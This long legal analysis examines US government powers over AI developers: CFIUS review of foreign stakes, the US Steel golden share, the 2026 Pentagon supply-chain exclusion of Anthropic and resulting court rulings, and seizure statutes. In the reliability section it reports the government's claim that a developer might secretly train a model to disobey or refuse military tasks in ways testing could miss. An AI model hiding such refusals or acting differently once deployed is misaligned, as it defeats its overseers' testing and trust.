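The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments for national security risks, such as an investor learning a company's secrets through a board seat. It can set conditions on a deal, and the president can block a deal or undo one that closed years ago. But CFIUS has no power over a developer without foreign investors, and it often cannot review a small stake that comes with no special rights. In 2025 the government used a CFIUS review to get a lasting veto over decisions at US Steel, so it might demand major concessions from an AI developer that needed foreign money.

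### When a minority stake counts

CFIUS works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4565. Until 2018 it could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. The statute defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, and sets no minimum ownership percentage. A fund with 5% of a developer and a veto over its research plans could therefore have control, while a fund with 15% and no special rights might not.

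Congress widened the law in 2018, partly because of a Pentagon report. As LawAI recounts, the report warned that China was avoiding review by buying minority stakes in American startups that worked on AI and other new technologies. CFIUS can now review an investment without control if the business develops critical technologies, operates or supplies critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans. The investment must also give the foreigner at least one of these rights:

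- access to nonpublic technical information about critical technologies or infrastructure
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate a director
- a say, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about the company's critical technologies, infrastructure or personal data.

A frontier model is probably not a critical technology. The statute defines that term with a closed list, which covers items that the export rules control for certain reasons and emerging technologies that Commerce controls under 50 U.S.C. § 4817. An executive order to CFIUS cannot add to the list, though LawAI thought that President Biden's 2022 order had made AI a critical technology. That order told the committee to consider AI when it weighs the risks of a deal, which matters only if the committee can review the deal. Model weights are no longer on Commerce's control list. But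 Commerce cited § 4817 in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, so for 18 days CFIUS could have argued that the company was developing a critical technology. A company that designs its own advanced chips, as Google does, fits the definition better.

CFIUS can more easily review investments in AI developers on the basis of the personal data they hold. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and the Treasury's rules generally cover a business that holds such data on more than a million people. If a developer qualifies only because of its data, a board seat for the investor brings the investment under review, but access to the developer's training methods does not, because the statute counts technical information only when it relates to critical technologies or infrastructure.

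### Gulf funds and other foreign shareholders

Several leading developers have taken money from foreign investors, including foreign governments' funds. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell which stakes CFIUS could review, because the companies have published little about what these investors received besides shares. The law also forbids officials to publish what parties file with CFIUS.

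CFIUS probably could not review an earlier purchase, in 2024, when an Abu Dhabi fund bought part of the Anthropic stake that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Those shares reportedly carried no voting rights, so the purchase was reviewable only if the fund also got a board role or technical access. If MGX asked for a board observer at Anthropic, the committee could review the investment even though an observer cannot vote. The same applies if an existing shareholder gains that right years after investing. Ordinary financial reports do not count as technical information, so a fund can use them to follow the value of its shares without coming under review.

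Foreign investment through an American venture fund is usually outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. A Gulf investor, for example, can sit on the fund's advisory committee without triggering review, as long as an American manager runs the fund and the investor has no control over its decisions and no access to the AI developer's technical information.

CFIUS also reviews some purchases and leases of land near ports and sensitive military sites, so an Emirati company that wanted to build a data center beside an air base might face a review even if it owned no part of the AI developer that would use the data center.

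### Filing and the timetable

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. The statute requires one when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive kinds of business. A voting stake below 10% never counts as substantial. The Treasury's rules set higher thresholds, requiring the investor to acquire at least 25% of the American business and the foreign government to own at least 49% of the investor. No Gulf fund is known to hold close to 25% of a leading American developer.

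The rules also require a filing for some investments in companies with critical technologies, if the company would need a license to export the technology to the investor. If Commerce put model weights back on its control list, a foreign fund might have to file before taking a small stake with a board seat in an AI developer.

Investors often file voluntarily because clearance protects a deal from later review. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false or incomplete information or seriously violated a condition. If the investor never files, CFIUS can review the deal at any time, because the statute sets no deadline.

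The parties can start with a declaration of about five pages, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. For a full notice, the committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has no vote but must analyze the threat from each investor. The deadlines stop running when government funding lapses, so a shutdown after December 11, 2026 would delay any AI investment then before the committee.

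### Conditions for an AI developer

CFIUS may "negotiate, enter into or impose" any condition that reduces a national security risk from a deal. It must first analyze the threat, the company's vulnerabilities and the possible consequences. It must also be able to check that the company complies. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes some common terms, such as requiring the company to keep sensitive technology and Americans' data in the United States and having the government vet its directors.

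If a Gulf fund took a stake in an AI developer, CFIUS would probably look first at what the fund could access. It could bar the fund from seeing model weights or training methods, and replace the fund's board observer with a government-approved director. It could also require the developer to appoint a security officer, an American citizen who would record the developer's contacts with the fund and report to the government. Much of the committee's concern would be about China. American officials pressed G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, to cut its ties to Huawei.

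A company that breaks its agreement with CFIUS faces penalties and a possible court order. CFIUS can also require it to file notice of other covered deals for up to five years.

The conditions CFIUS imposes on a transaction must address a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". The committee could easily justify denying a Qatari fund access to a developer's model weights. It would struggle to justify requiring the developer to test every model for help with biological weapons, because the model would be just as dangerous if all the shareholders were American. Government lawyers might answer that foreign money increases the risk by paying for larger training runs, but on that theory almost any foreign investment would let CFIUS regulate the whole company.

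LawAI calls CFIUS review in effect a licensing requirement for foreign investment in AI companies. That description is fair, but the license covers only the investment, so a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the money and train the same model with American capital, if it can raise enough.

### The TikTok divestiture order

If conditions are not enough, the president can suspend or prohibit the deal, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the order. The president must first find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to harm national security, and that other laws, apart from IEEPA, do not give him adequate power. In a 2024 memorandum, LawAI counted six deals that presidents had blocked since 2012, three of which involved semiconductor companies.

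The TikTok order shows that this power covers deals completed years earlier. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, and later merged it into TikTok. ByteDance did not notify CFIUS, which opened a review in 2019. On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American assets and its American users' data within 90 days. Section 721 lacks the exception for information found in IEEPA, the law he used for his separate TikTok bans.

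ByteDance challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that it went well beyond the Musical.ly purchase. The government let the deadline pass and never asked a court to force a sale, and in 2024 Congress passed a new law instead. The order still shows that a foreign company that buys a small American AI lab and builds its main product on the lab's work could lose much more than it bought. A developer that buys a small foreign-owned startup faces little risk from CFIUS.

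### What the government owes an investor

The leading case on CFIUS concerns Ralls, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, where it wanted to show off Sany's turbines. One site was inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for training, and the others were within seven miles of it. Ralls notified CFIUS of the purchase in June, after learning that the Pentagon would otherwise start a review itself.

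In July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. In August it also barred Ralls from selling the companies until Ralls had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. On September 28, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them within 90 days. Ralls had met with officials and answered their questions, but neither CFIUS nor the president had told it what evidence they relied on. The government later admitted that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

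Ralls sued, and the district court dismissed its case. The statute says the president's actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that this provision bars review of the president's decision but not of the procedure that led to it. To keep constitutional claims out of court, Congress would have had to make that intent very clear. The court also found that the case raised no political question, because Ralls was not asking it to decide whether the company's wind farms threatened national security.

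The Fifth Amendment's due process clause protects only against the loss of life, liberty or property, so Ralls also had to show a property interest. The government argued that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the president might undo the deal, and had passed up the chance to seek CFIUS review first. The court rejected both arguments because Ralls fully owned the companies under state law once the sale closed, and the rules allowed it to request review before or after closing.

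The court took its standard from cases about groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. Before the president acts, the government must tell the owner what it intends to do, share the unclassified evidence and let the owner respond. It may withhold classified evidence. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the judges sent the case back so that Ralls could get this process. They also revived Ralls's challenge to CFIUS's own order, which the president had since revoked, because such short-lived orders would otherwise escape review. The parties settled in 2015, and no court decided whether CFIUS had exceeded its powers.

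The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) thought the decision could have far-reaching implications for how the government reviews deals. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) was more cautious, because most parties notify CFIUS before they close, when their property interests are still contingent, and so may not be able to claim the same protection. This gives investors a reason to close first, which strengthens their constitutional claim, even though they then risk having to sell.

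Courts cannot review the president's judgment that an investor is dangerous or his decision to block the deal. If he ordered MGX to sell its shares in OpenAI, the fund could insist on seeing the unclassified evidence behind the order, such as business records and news reports, but could not ask a judge to weigh it. If the order rested on an intercepted phone call, MGX might never learn of the call. Congress requires all challenges under section 721 to be brought in the D.C. Circuit, where judges may look at classified evidence in private.

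### The US Steel golden share

Companies that reach an agreement with CFIUS rarely end up in court. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, and both companies sued, claiming the review had been unfair. President Trump ordered a new review and in June let the sale go ahead on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a "golden share", a special share with veto rights.

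According to Lawfare, the share reportedly gives the government a permanent say over any attempt to move US Steel's legal home abroad, cut its planned investments or relocate jobs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also publicly listed vetoes over moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name and closing plants early. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the share.

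Lawfare's defense of such a deal starts with the text of section 721, which allows "any agreement or condition" and does not rule out a golden share. Nippon could have refused the golden share, but accepted it in exchange for a purchase that the president could lawfully have blocked. The statute also lets officials consider domestic production and the capacity of defense industries, including their workforce. A veto over closing steel plants fits those factors reasonably well.

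The objection is that the government used a security review to run industrial policy. A Japanese owner would not obviously endanger the country by renaming US Steel. The statute also requires CFIUS to review its conditions periodically and end those that a threat no longer justifies, which is hard to reconcile with a perpetual share. And a company's consent means less when the president can block the deal without having to justify the decision to a judge. Lawfare concedes that some companies may be agreeing under duress.

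The critics have the stronger argument about the name and the headquarters, but the government has the stronger one about production. A court may never settle the dispute, because the companies that signed the agreement don't want to reopen it. According to Lawfare, a lawsuit is likely only if the administration routinely demands shares in exchange for permits and contracts. The administration's stake in Intel, which it got through a grant program rather than CFIUS, suggests that such demands might become routine.

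If a foreign company tried to buy control of an AI developer, the government could ask for a golden share like the one it received when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, with vetoes over releasing weights, moving training abroad or selling the company again. These vetoes would be easier to defend than the U.S. Steel terms about keeping the headquarters in Pittsburgh, because a foreign owner could use any of those decisions to get the technology out of the country. The government would find it much harder to justify the same vetoes in return for approving a Gulf fund's 3% stake. The developer could also refuse the terms and find another investor, though that gets harder as funding rounds reach tens of billions of dollars.

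## Exclusion from government supply chains

CFIUS has no power over a developer that takes only American investment, but federal agencies can still refuse to buy from it. Two statutes on supply chain risk also let an agency exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier's products in their work for the agency. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both statutes. The company had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. A federal judge in California set aside one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but it can't forbid a defense contractor to use Claude in work for other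 customers.

### Two definitions of supply chain risk

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". In 2018 the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gave a similar power to the heads of executive agencies generally. Judge Gregory Katsas summarizes that law in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

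| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary | The head of an executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
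| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence work or weapons | Information technology covered by the act |
| Notice | To committees of Congress; the supplier gets no hearing first | To the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Effect on contractors | They may not use the supplier for covered systems | They may not use the supplier in work for the agency |
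| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Under either statute, an official must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An official who skips the advance notice under § 4713 must also find that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and must then give the supplier a chance to respond as soon as practicable. Section 3252 does not require the official to give the supplier that chance. Lin supposed that Congress left this requirement out because most hostile adversaries are foreigners without due process rights.

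Neither statute lets the Pentagon cut a company off from the whole economy. An aerospace company would have to stop using Claude to write radar software for the Air Force, but it could still use Claude to design an airliner.

### From social media posts to removal orders

The Pentagon did not treat Anthropic as a risk before 2026. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, he warned that he might instead designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give way by 5:00 p.m. on February 27.

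At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, but neither his post nor Trump's cited a statute.

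The next week, on March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a four-page memorandum on the risks of using Claude. Hegseth made formal determinations under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received his letters the following day. The letters were narrower than his post. The § 3252 designation, for example, excluded Anthropic only from procurements involving national security systems. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth also found that the matter was urgent enough to skip advance notice under § 4713.

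On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into its current and future contracts. Civilian agencies had already acted on the president's post. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, among others, cancelled or suspended their use of Claude within days.

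On March 4, two days after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memorandum, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### The interim rulings

Challenges under FASCSA must be filed in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On March 9 it petitioned that court to review the § 4713 exclusion and filed a lawsuit in California against the government's other actions.

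Lin ruled first, on March 26, blocking the two posts and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. In the ruling, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command it "could just stop using Claude", whereas the broader measures looked to her like punishment.

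The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on April 8, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly. For months, the California order blocked one designation while the Pentagon could keep enforcing the other, so the injunction did little for contractors that wanted to use Claude in Pentagon projects.

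### Why Judge Lin set aside the § 3252 designation

On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company exceeded his authority, because § 3252 doesn't let him control what contractors do outside covered systems. The statute also doesn't let him exclude a company from other agencies.

She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. According to National Law Review's description of the ruling, a company that enforces its usage restrictions openly and in good faith is not doing that. This reading fits the text well, since a supplier that tells the Pentagon in advance what it will not allow, and offers to help the department move to another vendor, is difficult to work with but hardly an adversary.

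The Pentagon's evidence was also weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's technical witnesses explained that it could not, because the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to disobey and that testing might miss it. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

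Hegseth had also made procedural mistakes. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the only analysis in the record was Michael's. Nothing showed what less intrusive measures anyone had considered. The department admitted to procedural errors, and Lin held that they were not harmless.

### The retaliation claim in California

Anthropic claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. If the company shows all three, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

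Lin found direct evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

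The government has a better answer to the retaliation claim than Lin allowed. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term by Friday, which suggests that refusing was enough to exclude the company from Pentagon work. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated purposes, or why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it. Those wider measures did nothing to make weapons more reliable, so Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for them.

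Courts give officials more latitude in managing contracts than in regulating the public. Judge Lin held that the government was not entitled to this latitude because its boycott reached beyond federal contracts and was therefore an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win even if the latitude applied.

Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment. The government had damaged the company's reputation by officially labeling it an adversary, while taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond first. She cited *Ralls*, the wind farm case, and reasoned that the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its control over installed models.

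Anthropic lost only its separation-of-powers challenge to Trump's directive and its claims against some agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. Lin made the injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion in an opinion by Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The central question was whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

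They held that it does. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as defining the word as "arrange, operate, or control". Training a model to refuse a request controls how it works and can deny the user a function. On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" and called its manipulation of the model a "certainty" rather than a risk.

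Katsas did not need to reject Lin's reading of § 3252, because § 4713 is worded differently. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in § 3252, the older law, but "any person" and "manipulate" in § 4713. This is a good reason to think that § 4713 covers more conduct.

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" naturally means some other kind of attack, because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. It could also point out that Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

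The majority has a respectable argument about motive, but its definition of "manipulate" is hard to limit. Every software company arranges and controls how its product operates. A drone maker whose software prevents takeoff near an airport would meet the definition, and so would every leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The remaining limits would be the findings that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measures are available. The court asked only whether Hegseth's conclusions were reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), so having to make those findings may not restrain a determined secretary much.

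### The reliability argument

The Pentagon argues on practical grounds that a commander must know what a weapon or intelligence system will do. A missile defense system that relied on a model trained to avoid lethal autonomy might respond too slowly to an incoming missile. Katsas thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training.

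He relied on Claude's refusals of requests from government users and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. RedState reports that Anthropic had put press reports in the record identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

Lin had interpreted similar evidence very differently. She noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

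Neither incident shows Claude failing in combat. The Pentagon's fear that testing might miss a hidden refusal applies to any developer's model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May. If being a black box were sufficient grounds for exclusion, officials could exclude every AI supplier.

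But unlike the others, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it objected to particular military uses, and it trains its models to follow principles it chooses itself. A cautious official could reasonably expect those objections to influence a future model even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of essential software reserves control over lawful military uses.

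This concern also explains why the Pentagon might want more than the right to stop buying Claude directly. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, and the department might not know which ones. A ban that covers subcontractors removes Claude from those products too. But the concern does not justify interfering with a contractor's work for other customers.

### Notice and speech in the D.C. Circuit

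The majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon notified the company promptly, explained its reasons and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as finding that the steps that should have come before the decision "would not have affected" the outcome.

That reasoning leaves the notice rule with little force. A secretary who has already announced a final decision on social media is the least likely to change his mind after hearing from the supplier, so excusing the lack of notice as harmless would help him most. The claim of urgency was also questionable, since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The government could reply that it needed time to replace a system it was using in wartime, and that it already knew from months of negotiation what Anthropic would say. But those negotiations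 were about contract terms, and Anthropic had not had a chance to answer the claim, which turned out to be wrong, that it could switch off an installed model.

On the First Amendment, Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had focused on different speech, the company's public criticism of the department during the dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the contract dispute could plausibly explain, while Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott.

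The rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes and partly compatible on the Constitution. They conflict most directly on whether the Pentagon lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's refusal or because of its public complaints.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the May argument, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" and said she could find no evidence of malice, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

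Steptoe explains that Henderson thought § 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252. On that view, Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under either law. MeriTalk reports that she thought Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

She also objected that, under the ruling, another contractor that dislikes a defense secretary's new demand would have to accept it "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority answered that § 4713 covers only information technology and requires a finding about national security, so a secretary could not use it in a dispute over the price of boots. But the Pentagon buys software from thousands of companies, and many of them limit how customers may use it. Henderson was right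 that the majority's reading gives the department a new threat to use when negotiating with them.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's due process precedents, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

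Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, telling the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling defined "manipulate" so broadly, in what Law & Crime described as a "first time" case.

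The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the exclusion remains in force.

### Contractors and civil liberties groups

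The exclusion puts much of the work on companies that had no part in the dispute. Contractors must find where they use Claude, including in products they buy from others, and certify that they have removed it from their Pentagon work. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), several technology associations argued that these burdens had no justified connection to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the California case, trade groups complained of terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a lack of clear government guidance on work that Claude had helped produce. For example, it is unclear whether a company must rewrite logistics code that one of its programmers wrote with Claude two years ago.

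A contractor that gets this wrong may violate its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create that risk, because the California ruling does not protect against the § 4713 exclusion.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the uses Anthropic had refused to allow. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion* (2026) supported the company's request for early relief with a brief on government surveillance and the importance of Anthropic's advocacy. If the Pentagon can exclude a developer for refusing to assist with mass surveillance, other developers have a reason not to ask for such a limit. In California, 38 employees of AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing how the technology could go wrong.

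The Pentagon could answer that Congress and the courts decide which surveillance is lawful, and that a software company should not. That is a fair point about who sets the rules for the military, but a less persuasive reason to make a company sell a service for a purpose it considers dangerous, especially a purpose that Amodei said existing law was not written to address.

### The price of refusing

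An exclusion makes a developer's refusal expensive for the developer and its partners, but it cannot force the developer to supply anything. Anthropic kept both of its restrictions and remained free to train new models and sell them to private customers.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. Much of this fear came from Hegseth's claim that contractors could have no dealings with Anthropic. Lin blocked it within a month.

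The § 4713 exclusion by itself seems to have cost Anthropic far less. It stayed in force throughout the spring, when the government cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing. A developer with large commercial sales can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but a smaller company that depends on defense contracts for most of its income would probably accept the department's terms long before a court ruled.

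The threat may also influence larger rivals. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal let the government replace at least part of what it was giving up, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, though the timing does not prove that the designation caused the deal.

Excluding a leading developer also has drawbacks for the government. In April, a few weeks after the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really consider the company a saboteur. It also suggests that the Pentagon will struggle to maintain an exclusion when it badly needs what the supplier offers.

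Hegseth's February post declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but neither supply chain statute lets him require that. This limit was not tested, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. If Anthropic had refused further service, the Pentagon would have needed the DPA to keep it as a supplier.

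## Seizure, forced licensing and government ownership

The US government has no general power to take over an AI developer. The DPA no longer lets it requisition property. The remaining seizure laws cover communications facilities in wartime and factories that refuse military orders, and they fit a software company badly. Another law lets the government use patented or copyrighted work without permission and pay afterwards, but it doesn't require a company to hand over a secret file. If the government took over a leading developer, the Constitution would require it to pay the owners, perhaps as much as a trillion dollars. President Trump has preferred to acquire shares by agreement, as he did with Intel in 2025.

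### What survives of the seizure power

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the pandemic had reinforced a view of the DPA as a way to "nationalize" industry. But the requisition title, which best fit that view, ended on June 30, 1953, according to Levin (2025), who testified to Congress for the Congressional Research Service.

One older seizure law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (now 50 U.S.C. § 3816), is still in force. It is one of two statutes whose conditions the Truman administration admitted it had not met when it seized the steel mills in 1952. Under the section, titled *Utilization of industry*, the president can order goods for the armed forces from any company with "a plant, mine, or other facility" that can make them. If the company refuses, or supplies goods of the wrong kind or quality, he can take immediate possession of the facility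 and have a government agency run it. He doesn't need a war or a national emergency. The government must pay rent, and the company can avoid seizure by filling the order.

The law covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, although most customers buy access to a model as a service. A copy of the weights on a drive is closer to an article. Congress must also have authorized the purchase "exclusively" for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission. A developer would argue that this rules out general-purpose models that banks and schools also use. The government would have a fairly strong argument that "exclusively" describes the purchase and not the product, so a budget line for military AI would be enough.

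For an order above $25 million, the president must notify two committees of Congress and wait 60 days, during which either house can veto the order. That veto is unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha*, so a court would have to decide whether the rest of the power survives without it. An order as large as Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, would raise this problem. The president could avoid it by placing a $20 million order, though a judge might be reluctant to let the government seize a huge data center over so small a purchase.

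The law favors the government more than Title I of the DPA does on one point. It treats a facility as capable of making a product if the president finds that the company could readily convert it to do so. This would make it easier for him to order something a developer does not sell, such as a version of Claude without its safeguards.

But he could seize only a facility that belongs to the company that refused. A developer that rents its computing power from Amazon or Google may own little except offices. If it owned a data center, officials who seized it could probably access the weights stored there, but the government would only be renting the facility and would not own the company or its secrets.

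### War plants and communications networks

Under *Industrial mobilization*, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, the president can seize a plant whose owner refuses an order or a reasonable price, but only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The plant must be equipped to make weapons or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be readily convertible to make them. The section has no $25 million rule and does not require an exclusively military purchase. It was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026.

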